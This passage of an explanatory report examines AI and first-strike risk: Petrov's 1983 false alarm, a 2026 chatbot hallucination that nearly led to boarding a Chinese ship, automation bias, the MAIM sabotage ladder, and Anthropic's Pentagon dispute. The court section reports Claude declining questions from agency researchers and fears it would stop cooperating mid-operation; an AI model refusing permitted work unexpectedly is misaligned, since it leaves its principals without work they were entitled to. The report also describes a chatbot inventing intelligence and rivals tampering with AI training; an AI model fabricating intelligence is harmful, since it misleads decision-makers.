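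He gave the BBC two more reasons in 2013. The alert had passed through nearly thirty levels of automatic verification, and it struck him as suspiciously clear. The operators watching the satellite images also told him they couldn't see any missiles. But the rules required him to rely on the computer's readings, and he treated the operators as a support service. He reported a malfunction anyway. Investigators later blamed sunlight reflecting off high clouds, which the satellites had misidentified as rocket engine flames.

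According to Hoffman, Petrov made his decision about five minutes after the first alarm. A missile from the American Midwest would have taken around half an hour to arrive, and Soviet ground radars could have detected it only after it rose above the horizon. Petrov told the BBC that, 23 minutes after the alarm, he realised nothing had happened. Looking back, he put the odds that the attack was real at 50-50.

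The evidence doesn't show that Petrov alone prevented a nuclear war, though his story is often told that way. He had no authority to launch missiles. When an organisation honoured him in New York in 2006, Russia's mission to the United Nations said that a decision to retaliate would have needed confirmation from several systems, including ground radars. The best-known details come from his own memory, years later. But a report that the attack was real would have reached very frightened leaders with perhaps 20 minutes left to decide. If they had launched on warning, they would have carried out a first strike while believing that they were retaliating.

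### Two different checks

Petrov and the American officials both rejected a machine's conclusion, but they had different ways of testing it.

| | Missile alarm, 1983 | Chinese ship, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Machine's conclusion | Five American missiles were in flight | The cargo included nuclear-weapons components |
| Grounds for doubt | Too few missiles, a new system, nothing visible to the operators | A closer look at the intelligence behind the report |
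| Time for checking | A few minutes | Not public |
| Likely cost of more delay | Possible loss of missiles and leaders | The ship might reach port |

Petrov compared the alarm with what he knew about war and what other people could see. He could not examine the satellites' software or ask what else might have produced the signal. The American officials could go back to the underlying intelligence, which was a better check because it could show where the mistake came from as well as that the conclusion was doubtful.

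They probably could have taken longer, too. A cargo ship travelling at 14 knots covers about 340 nautical miles in a day. Unless it was close to its destination, aircraft could have followed it while analysts checked the manifest. The ship was not about to destroy anything, so waiting would have carried fairly little risk. The late check is more worrying because an officer tracking a freighter usually can't excuse acting on one machine's report by saying there was only half an hour to decide.

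### How likely is a false alarm to be false?

Suppose again that a warning system detects 99 per cent of real attacks and gives a false alarm on 1 per cent of days without one. How sure an alarm should make a leader of an attack depends on how likely an attack was before the alarm, which statisticians call the prior probability, so the leader should not automatically be 99 per cent sure.

If the prior probability of an attack on a given day is one in 10,000, a million such days would include 100 with an attack, and the system would detect 99 of them. It would also give false alarms on 1 per cent of the other 999,900 days, or 9,999 times. Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms, about 1 per cent, would be real.

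If a crisis has raised the prior to one in ten, 1,000 days would bring 99 detected attacks and nine false alarms. Of the 108 alarms, 99 would be real, which is the 92 per cent mentioned earlier.

| | Chance of attack before the alarm | After the alarm | If a second, independent sensor then sees nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet day | 0.01% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Crisis | 10% | 92% | 10% |

On the quiet day, p, the estimated chance of attack, stays far below any plausible break-even threshold even after the alarm. In the crisis, the same alarm raises p above even a cautious government's threshold of 0.8. Petrov's own estimate of 0.5 falls between these cases. At those odds, a government with a threshold of 0.8 would do better to wait, but one whose threshold had dropped to 0.3 would do better to launch.

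The last column assumes that the second sensor is as good as the first and that the two don't fail for the same reasons. If the second sensor detects nothing, its reading cancels out the alarm and p returns to its starting value. Ground radars could have done this for the Soviet Union in 1983, because sunlight on clouds would not have set them off. But they would have taken many more minutes, and a government that fears losing its missiles on the ground may not wait.

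Petrov's argument about the number of missiles worked like a second sensor. If only one real attack in 100 would begin with five missiles, but half of all malfunctions would show a number that small, seeing only five would reduce p in the crisis from 92 to about 18 per cent. Both assumed rates are guesses, as Petrov's were, but they show that an officer with no other instrument can still learn a lot by asking whether an alarm looks like a real attack.

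The same reasoning applies to cargo. If one ship in 10,000 carried parts for a nuclear weapon, and a chatbot judged manifests correctly 99 per cent of the time, only about 1 per cent of the ships it flagged would be carrying them. The prior probability for this ship must have been higher, since there was a war on and the analyst presumably had some reason to look at it. But it is hard to believe it was high enough to justify sending aircraft on one uncorroborated answer. Formatting the answer as an intelligence report and sending it to more offices added no independent evidence, because everybody who read it was relying on the same mistake.

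### Why people believe the machine

The figures hold only if people use an alarm sensibly, and experiments on automation bias suggest that they often don't. In the study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick that Horowitz cites, students carried out a simulated flight task. Those with an automated aid missed about 41 per cent of the events it failed to flag, while those without one missed about 3 per cent. Other instruments showed what was happening, but many of the students with the aid had stopped checking them.

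Real crews have made similar mistakes. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery classified a British Tornado jet as an enemy missile. The crew had about a minute to decide, and had poor connections to other units that might have recognised the aircraft. They fired and killed both airmen. The human in the loop had approved the shot with little information besides the machine's classification.

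Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) tested how knowledge of AI affects this kind of judgement in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. After participants answered, some saw advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. People who knew almost nothing about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among people who knew a lot. Participants also responded differently when told that the adviser was highly competent.

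The participants were members of the public looking at pictures with nothing at stake, so the results don't show how often a trained officer would make the same mistake. But they suggest that an army could make over-reliance more common by giving AI to many people with a little training. According to TechRadar, more than 1.3 million Pentagon personnel had used its GenAI.mil service within five months. Several veteran intelligence officials told CNN that younger analysts who are used to such tools may trust them without enough scrutiny.

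Horowitz predicted that armed forces will trust new AI systems too much at first and too little later, and the ship incident fits the first part of that prediction. The American military was adopting AI faster than it was agreeing on ways to check the output. American officials told CNN that different parts of the military use different systems and safety standards, with no single rule for verifying what AI produces. They also said that the technology increases pressure on analysts to work quickly.

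The later distrust could also be dangerous. A commander who has just cancelled an operation because of a chatbot's mistake might dismiss a correct warning the following month. If that warning concerned a missile launch, the government could lose its chance to protect its leaders. Officers need to know what kinds of question a system answers badly, and they can't learn that from a single near miss.

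### Humans did catch the error

The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* makes the incident look like a misuse of resources, because officials found the mistake before anyone acted on it at sea. On that reading, the system worked, since officials at one of its several layers caught what the analyst had missed.

That is a fair point about this incident, but we can't judge how reliable the layers are from one success. If such checks caught 90 per cent of serious errors, they would have only a 12 per cent chance of catching 20 in a row. One source told CNN that the hallucination, a chatbot's confident invention of something false, was not an isolated case. People also tend to hear only about the errors that somebody caught. If nobody catches an error, an attack on the wrong target may look like the result of ordinary bad intelligence.

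In their letter, Raskin and Garcia cited an American strike on an Iranian primary school, which they said killed 123 children, as another example of AI misuse. But the letter does not establish that AI caused the strike, because they wrote about faulty advice from a chatbot as something the public would have a right to know "if" it had happened.

The chatbot could bring armed forces close to a confrontation because it changed what people believed, even though it was not a weapon and, as Perfil points out, gave no military orders. People chose the question, accepted the answer, planned the boarding and then stopped it. A rule that people must approve every attack would have changed nothing, because people were already in charge. Several governments have made pledges about human control of nuclear launch, but these don't cover an analyst's search through shipping records.

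AI is only part of the problem. In July 1993 the United States accused another Chinese ship, the Yinhe, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American warships and aircraft followed it for weeks. Inspectors searched it in the Saudi port of Dammam in late August and early September and found none of the chemicals. No chatbot was involved; American officials had wrongly trusted their human and technical sources. AI may simply let people make the same mistake more often and with less effort.

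### From a boarding to a missile alarm

The Yinhe incident also supports the objection that a boarding is very different from a first strike. China was furious in 1993, but it agreed to the inspection and nobody fired. Even if American troops had boarded the ship in 2026 and a fight had broken out, both governments would have had many opportunities to stop before anyone considered nuclear weapons. "Almost started a war" is one anonymous person's judgement, and Perfil notes that there isn't enough public evidence to say whether the operation would have led to a clash at all.

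A boarding could still make a first strike more likely by changing how each side interprets its next warning. If American troops killed Chinese sailors over a cargo that didn't exist, China might refuse to believe it was an accident, and both countries might put their forces on alert. In the worked example, the same alarm means a 1 per cent chance of attack on a quiet day and 92 per cent in a crisis. An officer in Petrov's position would then have much better reason to believe the alarm.

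The risk of war from one boarding might be tiny. Suppose the boarding has a 10 per cent chance of creating a severe crisis that lasts 13 days, as the Cuban missile crisis did. If the chance of a false alarm is 1 per cent each day, the chance of at least one during the crisis is about 12 per cent. The chance that the boarding leads to both a crisis and a false alarm is then about 1.2 per cent, and leaders would still have to act on the alarm for a war to start. That is far from "almost a war", but few people would knowingly accept that risk to search one cargo ship.

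More time and better communication would reduce the danger. Shen Yi of Fudan University told the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that AI creates risks when armed forces put speed ahead of verification (Feng, 2026, *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*). Chinese analysts in the newspaper called for China and the United States to cooperate on AI safety. A Chinese state newspaper can easily make this argument about an American mistake, but the advice would apply equally to Chinese analysts using Chinese chatbots.

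### Would better intelligence keep the peace?

AI might also prevent mistakes like these. In July 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded the aircraft climbing, but crew members told the captain it was descending towards them. Software that detected the contradiction and alerted him might have saved the airliner. A good AI system could also have compared the 2026 report with the original manifest, or alerted Petrov's superiors that sunlight was striking the clouds at an angle that might cause a false alarm.

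Fewer false alarms would generally make everyone safer, even though leaders have more reason to believe an alarm from a better system. Suppose a government strikes whenever an alarm takes p above 0.8. With the original detector, an alarm leads to a strike only if the government already puts the chance of attack that day above about 4 per cent. If engineers cut false alarms by a factor of ten, that threshold falls to about 0.4 per cent. The better detector will cause fewer mistaken strikes unless days above the lower threshold are more than ten times as common as days above the higher one. That could happen in a long confrontation, but the government would also need to trust the detector enough to act on it alone. If it keeps requiring confirmation from an independent source, it can have the benefit of fewer false alarms without the extra danger.

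Better intelligence can reassure leaders in quieter times, too. In the late 1950s many Americans feared that the Soviet Union was building far more long-range missiles than the United States. By September 1961, satellite photographs had helped American intelligence reduce its estimate of Soviet launchers for these missiles to between 10 and 25. Leaders who learned this had much less reason to expect a Soviet first strike, so p should have fallen.

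But during the Berlin crisis that same month, Carl Kaysen, a White House aide, circulated a study of how a small American surprise attack might destroy most of the Soviet force. The study was plausible partly because the force had turned out to be so small and exposed. Kennedy never ordered such an attack, but the improved intelligence had reduced both p and L1, the expected loss from striking first.

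AI that analyses satellite images could show a government that a rival's missile trucks are still in their garages. That would give the government good reason to think no attack is coming, but it would also show where to aim. Knowing where to aim matters less when the rival has submarines that nobody can find, because destroying the trucks would not prevent retaliation.

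## Attacking a rival's AI project before it succeeds

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) predict that governments will attack rivals' AI projects before they produce a weapon, because they will fear what a rival could do once its project succeeds. They think the threat of such attacks could keep the peace by discouraging anyone from trying to dominate the world with AI. Critics doubt that governments could agree on which projects are too dangerous, or that one nuclear power would bomb another's computers.

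Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco. When the paper appeared, Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI, which supplies AI to the American military. Eric Schmidt expects rival armies of drones to deter each other, and in the paper he applies a similar idea to the race to build AI software.

### Why a rival would sabotage the project

Superintelligence, which nobody has built yet, means AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state close to building it would endanger its rivals, because the state could use the system to dominate them or could lose control of it, which might threaten everyone. They expect the rivals to disable the project rather than wait, and they call the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. States then have a reason not to make an aggressive bid for AI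 dominance, because they can expect others to sabotage it.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, think a country could gain a decisive lead in AI even if its rivals were only months behind, as may be the case with the United States and China. It could do so through an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build better AI systems. The country might then develop new weapons faster than anyone could respond to them, perhaps including missile defences that made nuclear retaliation useless.

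Hendrycks and colleagues describe a series of escalating steps a government could take against a rival's AI project. It would start by spying on the project. Its hackers, or insiders it had recruited or blackmailed, could then tamper with the training so that the finished system worked badly. If this failed, the government could openly use cyberattacks against a data centre's cooling system or a nearby power plant. The next step would be a missile strike on the data centre, though Hendrycks and colleagues think this would probably be unnecessary. The last step would be to widen the conflict by threatening things unrelated to AI.

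Schmidt described much the same steps in his 2025 TED talk, speaking as a leader who had fallen behind in the race. ZeroHedge quotes him saying that he would try to steal his rival's code, then send in spies, then tamper with the rival's model. His next choice was "Bomb your data center." He asked whether that sounded insane, and said such conversations were already taking place around nuclear opponents. In his 2026 interview with Gardels, he suggested only that data centres might come to look like targets.

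### A preventive motive

People who write about MAIM, including TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, often call the sabotage preemptive. Hendrycks and Khoja compare it to American "preemption" of Iran's nuclear programme. In this report's terms, the motive is preventive, because the target is the rival's future power. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a rival with sole access to superintelligence would look like an imminent threat, but only the ability to attack would be imminent, and the rival might never use it. The lower steps on the ladder are also too limited to count as a first strike, since a government that corrupts some training data has not started a war.

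A government considering a preventive attack has to estimate q, the chance that its rival will dominate it if it does not attack. Let D be its loss if that happens, C its loss from attacking, including from any retaliation, and s the chance that the attack stops the project. Attacking has the lower expected loss when q is greater than C/(s × D). In these invented examples, D is 100.

| Attack | C | s | Attack is worthwhile if q exceeds |
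|---|---|---|---|
| Covert cyberattack | 2 | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| Missile strike | 40 | 0.8 | 0.50 |
| Missile strike on a project that may recover | 40 | 0.4 | 1.00 |

The cyberattack probably won't work, but its downsides are so small that a 10 per cent chance of being dominated by the rival would justify it. A missile strike needs much stronger evidence of that threat, and no amount of evidence is enough if the project has a good chance of recovering. This supports Hendrycks and colleagues' expectation that states would start with sabotage and might never use missiles.

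Countries that are far behind in AI have the strongest motive to attack a rival's project. According to TIME, Putin has little chance of getting superintelligence first. Hendrycks and Khoja think a country like Russia might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

### Prediction and recommendation

Hendrycks and colleagues write that MAIM "already describes the strategic picture AI superpowers find themselves in", because AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage. They deny advocating attacks, but they recommend ways to keep the standoff stable. They say governments should explain their ladders of escalation to each other, so that nobody mistakes a small cyberattack for the start of a war, and should put the largest data centres far from cities. They also suggest that inspectors, perhaps helped by AI, could check what a data centre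 is doing, so that rivals would leave ordinary commercial computing alone.

Six months later Hendrycks and Khoja put more weight on the recommendations. They called the existing situation "unstructured preemption" and argued that MAIM would make it more orderly through talks, inspections and checks on where AI chips are. They also want states to avoid fortifying their projects in ways rivals would see as a drastic escalation.

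Governments don't yet behave as though a rival's AI project threatened their survival. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that the United States has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports, and has let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government that seriously expected to have to sabotage Chinese AI would be unlikely to supply the chips. The same paper finds little public evidence that China is trying to reach superintelligence first. This could change quickly, particularly if Chinese leaders believe Donald Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

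Iskander Rehman of RAND and his colleagues object that threatening to sabotage another country's AI is "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these critics mistake self-defence for aggression, because the rival's bid for dominance comes first. They think states could treat such a bid as an act of war, and they expect diplomats to become more tolerant of sabotage as the danger becomes clearer. But both sides can use this argument. If an American company believed it was building a better product while Chinese officials believed it was building the means to rule them, the argument from self-defence would excuse a Chinese attack.

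### Comparison with nuclear deterrence

The name MAIM is modeled on mutual assured destruction, the condition in which two nuclear powers both have a second-strike capability. Hendrycks and Khoja say they use the parallel mainly to explain MAIM, and they object when critics judge MAIM by the standards of nuclear deterrence.

| | Mutual assured destruction | Mutual assured AI malfunction |
|---|---|---|
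| Threat | Destroying the enemy's country after it attacks | Disabling the rival's AI project before it succeeds |
| What rivals can observe | Missile silos, tests and launches | Large data centres, but not easily what their software can do |
| Can a state repeat the act? | Hardly, since one exchange could ruin both countries | Yes, and the target can rebuild |
| Who can retaliate? | A state whose nuclear weapons survive the first strike | The target, by sabotage or by other means, if it identifies the saboteur |

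MAIM threatens a much smaller loss. Hendrycks and Khoja report that Rehman and colleagues, and separately David Abecassis, doubt that it is large enough to deter anyone, since a state that gives up its project to avoid sabotage loses the project anyway. In an example from *Against racing to AGI*, each country gets 3 if neither races to build advanced AI, and a country that races alone gets 4. Suppose rivals would sabotage 90 per cent of attempts to race alone. If a failed attempt leaves the country with 3, the same as if it had never tried, racing is worth 3.1 on average, slightly more than holding back. If failure leaves it with 2, racing is worth only 2.2. In this example, the threat deters a country only if failing leaves it worse off than never trying.

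A state whose AI project was sabotaged would probably end up worse off, having spent billions of dollars on it. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) can be useful even against a state that races anyway. The state would have to spend money protecting its project, it might choose less dangerous methods to avoid provoking an attack, and its rivals would learn something about its intentions if it refused to negotiate. *Against racing to AGI* also includes carefully designed deterrence among possible alternatives to a race, though it puts more emphasis on cooperation.

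A government can demonstrate sabotage on a small scale, whereas demonstrating nuclear retaliation would start a nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja think early, limited attacks could show a rival that it has crossed a line. But the rival may also learn from each attack which weakness to fix. Analysts believe Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium-enrichment plant at Natanz, destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges in 2009 and 2010, but Iran soon replaced them.

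The threat is also less mutual than the name implies. The United States and China could each sabotage the other's projects, but Russia has little advanced AI to lose. If the United States wanted to retaliate against Russian sabotage, it would have to attack something else, which would widen the conflict from the start.

Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that states could always tell who was responsible for an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the risk of sabotage can discourage a project even if no one can identify the saboteur. That is a reasonable point about deterrence, but uncertainty about blame is also dangerous. Training runs and cooling systems sometimes fail by accident. In a crisis, a government might mistake such a failure for sabotage and retaliate for an attack that never happened, as Schelling's frightened radar operators might have done.

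### Deciding when to attack

A threat to sabotage "dangerous" AI is of little use unless the other side knows what counts as dangerous. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that a term like artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that matches people at most mental work, is too vague. They instead draw the line at an intelligence recursion, in which a huge number of AI systems design their successors with no human involvement.

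Developers are likely to approach that line gradually. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that they may already have started, because programs that write code have become crucial to AI engineering. A foreign spy might find it very hard to tell a laboratory where people still make a tenth of the decisions from one where they make none.

It could be too late to stop a recursion, in which AI develops better AI, by the time it is obvious. Abecassis argues that the process might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections allow months or years, and that states could agree on earlier thresholds for intervening if necessary. An earlier threshold would leave more time to respond, but it would also put a greater number of harmless projects at risk of attack.

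Hendrycks and Khoja don't think the line has to be exact. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival has taken down the US power grid. This isn't very strong evidence that an inexact line deters attacks, because rivals may have had other reasons to hold back. A recursion would also be harder to notice than a grid failure, because it would take place inside a company's computers.

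Rehman and colleagues worry that poor intelligence would lead states to attack too soon, and Jason Ross Arnold worries that sudden advances would catch states off guard. Hendrycks and Khoja accept both dangers but attribute them to the race for superintelligence rather than to MAIM. They are right that governments could fear a rival's AI even without MAIM. But threatening sabotage also gives the threatened state a reason to protect its project, and its rivals may then think they have to attack before the protection is finished.

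Suppose a country starts moving its main data centre underground, which would cut a missile strike's chance of success from 0.8 to 0.4. In the table of attacks, a strike is worthwhile now if q is above 0.5, but never worthwhile once the work is done. A rival would have to decide during construction, when it knew less about what the project could achieve. Hendrycks and colleagues expect an underground data centre to take several years longer to build than an ordinary one, so the rival would have plenty of time to notice the work. *Against racing to AGI* notes that if states hardened their projects against spies and hackers, ballistic missiles might be the only remaining threat. Better security would then remove a rival's less violent options.

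But it is hard to ask AI developers to remain vulnerable. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves want to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists, and some of the security that stops terrorists will also hinder foreign spies. In an earlier interview reported by DatacenterDynamics, Schmidt predicted that the United States and China would each keep a few extremely powerful computers on army bases, surrounded by barbed wire. Rivals could easily see such a base as the kind of escalation Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid, even if the government only wanted to prevent theft.

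### What would survive an attack

Hendrycks and Khoja think advanced AI projects would be hard to hide because they need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres that give off a lot of heat. A country could spread the work over many smaller sites, but this would help less than spreading nuclear weapons over many submarines. One surviving submarine can destroy a country's cities, while a surviving data centre with a tenth of the project's chips can only continue the work much more slowly. An attacker that mainly wants to gain time therefore doesn't have to find every site.

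The time an attack gains depends on how fast the software improves. If researchers cut the computing they need by two-thirds each year, then after about two years a project that lost nine-tenths of its chips could do the same work with the rest. Destroying a data centre also leaves its engineers' knowledge intact, and copies of the software may exist elsewhere. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* predicts that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. Destroying a small set of targets would then no longer prevent it.

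Hendrycks and Khoja hope sabotage would hold off the most dangerous projects for some years, while states set up inspections they could trust. Delaying projects is more achievable than preventing them permanently, but governments would have to use the time well, and repeated attacks on each other's laboratories might make inspections harder to negotiate.

### Attacking a nuclear power

Governments have attacked other countries' weapons programmes before. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, when neither country had nuclear weapons. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme before its first test in 1964 but decided against it, even though China couldn't yet have retaliated with a nuclear weapon. These cases, like Hendrycks and Khoja's comparison with Iran, are weak precedents for attacks on AI projects, because the United States and China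 would each be attacking a country that could destroy its cities.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* describes a war by either side to stop seemingly harmless activity as hard to imagine. Leaders may also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would reduce the risk of preventive war but might lead them to neglect other dangers from AI. Hendrycks and Khoja expect more foresight, since intelligence agencies need little excuse to spy on a rival's technology and prepare to disrupt it. Both views can be right, because leaders need far less conviction to prepare a cyberattack than to order a missile strike.

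The same paper gives a reason not to rule out the missile strike. During the Cuban missile crisis, the United States accepted some risk of nuclear war rather than let the Soviet Union keep missiles in Cuba. A government might accept a similar risk if it could clearly see that its rival's AI was rapidly improving itself.

An AI race could also make a war over Taiwan more likely, because Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Hendrycks and Khoja say powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. China might consider interfering with chip shipments from Taiwan less dangerous than firing missiles at the American mainland, but doing so could start the war that Luckey wants to deter.

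### Promising not to use the advantage

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider how the United States could make its rivals less afraid of its AI. It would have to convince them that it wouldn't threaten their survival even if it became able to do so easily. Hendrycks and Khoja say that states cannot trust such assurances. Patell and Guest object that Hendrycks and Khoja never consider whether a government could deliberately build that trust.

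Fearon's problem of promises about future power is especially hard to solve with powerful AI. A government might promise to forfeit a large sum if it broke its word, but AI could make it so rich that the sum no longer mattered. Leaders also change, so a rival that trusted the present American government might not trust the next one, or might expect any government to become more aggressive once it could dominate the world. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the United States gained from it.

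Patell and Guest think restraint is more practical if rivals already have doubts. Rivals may not be sure that AI can give any country such dominance, that the United States will be the one to achieve it, or that the United States would use it against them. Suppose a rival puts these chances at 50, 50 and 40 per cent, each assuming the previous one comes true. Then q is 0.10, the threshold for the cyberattack in the table. If the United States can reassure the rival enough to halve the third estimate, q falls to 0.05. To justify the missile strike, the rival would need to put each of the three chances at about 80 per cent.

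One measure Patell and Guest discuss is writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that AI models are trained to follow. Companies would probably have to take part too, because foreign governments may not distinguish companies from the state. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military writers treated the success of Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, AlphaGo, as a sign of American state power.

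A government could combine these measures with deterrence, making its own promises while preparing to sabotage a rival that made none. But the preparations would make its promises less convincing, because a rival that found hackers in its data centre would struggle to tell whether they were there to defend the balance of power or to overturn it.

### Data centres in the Iran war

In 2026, on the day after the United States and Israel opened their war with Iran, Iranian drones struck American-owned data centres in the Gulf, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*. Amazon said that drones had hit two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and that a nearby strike had damaged a third in Bahrain. NDTV's *Drone Strikes On Middle East Data Centres Signal Pivot In Next-Gen Warfare* notes that the company didn't say whose drones they were.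 The strikes started fires, and the water used to put them out did further damage. Banking apps and other services stopped working.

The United States and Israel attacked data centres in Tehran linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards, according to UNN's *Data centers have become new strategic targets in the Middle East war* (2026). In July the Guards claimed to have hit Amazon's main site in Bahrain again, this time with cruise missiles. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) traces the claim to Iranian state-linked media.

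These attacks support one part of Hendrycks and colleagues' argument, that data centres are easy to damage and slow to repair. More than six months after the first strikes, one Amazon site in Abu Dhabi and another in Bahrain were still mostly offline. Data centres for advanced AI tend to be much larger, which makes them easier to hit. They cost at least $50 billion per gigawatt of capacity, so the five-gigawatt complex planned in Abu Dhabi could cost $250 billion.

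The attacks are weak evidence of whether a state would start a war to stop a rival's AI, because the war had already begun and the Amazon sites mostly ran ordinary business software. Experts quoted by UNN suggested that Iran chose Amazon because the company has a $1.2 billion contract to supply AI and other computing to Israel. If so, Iran was attacking a supplier to its enemy, as countries at war have long attacked railways and refineries. Iran also had no reason to fear that hitting a data centre would provoke an American attack, because American aircraft were already bombing the country.

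The strikes may still affect where companies build. OpenAI had agreed to use a fifth of the Abu Dhabi complex but hasn't signed a lease, according to people who spoke to the newspaper, and Emirati officials have raised the possibility of putting data centres underground. A rival trying to stop an American AI project might expect a milder response to bombing a site in the Gulf than to bombing one in Texas. If the danger leads companies to keep their most advanced AI in the United States, a rival will have fewer targets it can hit without attacking American territory.

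## Limits on what machines may decide: Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon and the pledges on nuclear launch

American forces used Claude, Anthropic's language model, in the 2026 war with Iran, although the company's contract talks with the Pentagon had already collapsed. Anthropic would not let the military use Claude in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon would accept no limits except the law. AI researchers had been asking for restrictions on autonomous weapons since 2015, and seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have endorsed keeping people in control of nuclear weapons. Nearly all of these limits govern who decides to fire, and they do much less to address AI that exposes a country's forces or misinforms the person deciding.

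### The open letters

The Future of Life Institute (2015), a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, released an open letter against autonomous weapons at an AI conference in Buenos Aires. Its early signers included Musk, Stephen Hawking and Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, according to Future Timeline's *Autonomous weapons* (2015). More than 20,000 people eventually signed, about 3,000 of them researchers in AI or robotics.

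The signers gave the example of an armed quadcopter that hunts for people who match set criteria. They excluded cruise missiles and drones whose human pilots choose every target, according to the copy posted by EDGE3 (2015), a company that signed. They thought such autonomous weapons could be feasible "within years, not decades" and that if one major power built them, others would follow. Because the weapons would need no rare materials, the signers expected terrorists and dictators to have them soon too. They wanted a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control".

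In August 2017, two weeks before his posts about a third world war, Musk and 115 other founders of AI and robotics companies warned the United Nations in a letter that autonomous weapons would let armies fight faster than people can comprehend. In 2018, Musk and Google DeepMind signed a pledge not to take part in or support the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons, which the signers called dangerously destabilising.

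None of the three documents mentions a first strike. The signers were more worried about weapons spreading than about a crisis between two governments. They came closest in 2015, when they said that replacing soldiers with machines would lower the threshold for going to battle, an argument Hinton made ten years later. Their point about speed is also relevant to first strikes, because leaders who have less time to check a warning are more likely to act on a false one.

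### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The military used Claude for intelligence analysis, simulations, operational planning and cyber operations. Amodei wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that the company's contracts had never included mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

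The disagreement became public early in 2026, after news reports that American forces had used Claude in the operation to capture Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's leader. The Pentagon wanted permission to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". According to Common Dreams, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell called this a simple, commonsense request and said no company would dictate how the military makes operational decisions. He gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree.

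American law doesn't ban autonomous weapons, so a contract for all lawful purposes would allow them. Pentagon policy, Directive 3000.09, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but doesn't require a person to approve each attack. The Pentagon could also rewrite the directive.

Amodei refused the day before the deadline. He said the Pentagon's latest contract language had "made virtually no progress" on either limit, according to Fortune (2026). Officials had threatened to label Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain and to force the company to remove the limits under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry. Amodei pointed out that the first threat treated Claude as a danger to national security and the second as essential to it.

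On 27 February Donald Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. That night OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon. OpenAI accepted all lawful uses, but said the contract would not let its models independently direct autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. It also said its models would run only in the cloud, not aboard weapons. These terms may keep OpenAI's models out of some weapons, but the limit on autonomous weapons depends on law and on a Pentagon policy that doesn't require a person to approve each attack. News organisations reported that xAI, and later Google, had also accepted all lawful uses.

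### The courts and the present position

On 3 March the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, barred Anthropic from the Pentagon's supply chain under two laws. Anthropic challenged both decisions. In August a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, struck down the first. She found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against the company for speaking publicly about AI policy, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

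On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other decision by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the government didn't have to show hostile intent under FASCSA. The majority noted that Claude had declined to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and that Anthropic believed a possible military operation would break its terms. They thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Claude would stop cooperating during an operation and cost lives. The dissenting judge thought the law did require malicious intent.

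The evidence about a possible operation seems to conflict with Amodei's February statement that Anthropic had never objected to particular operations. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer adds that Anthropic later resolved the refusals. Either way, an unexpected refusal is a different problem from a contractual limit, because planners who know about the limit beforehand can choose other software.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed similar rulings for the government in three major cases since 2018.

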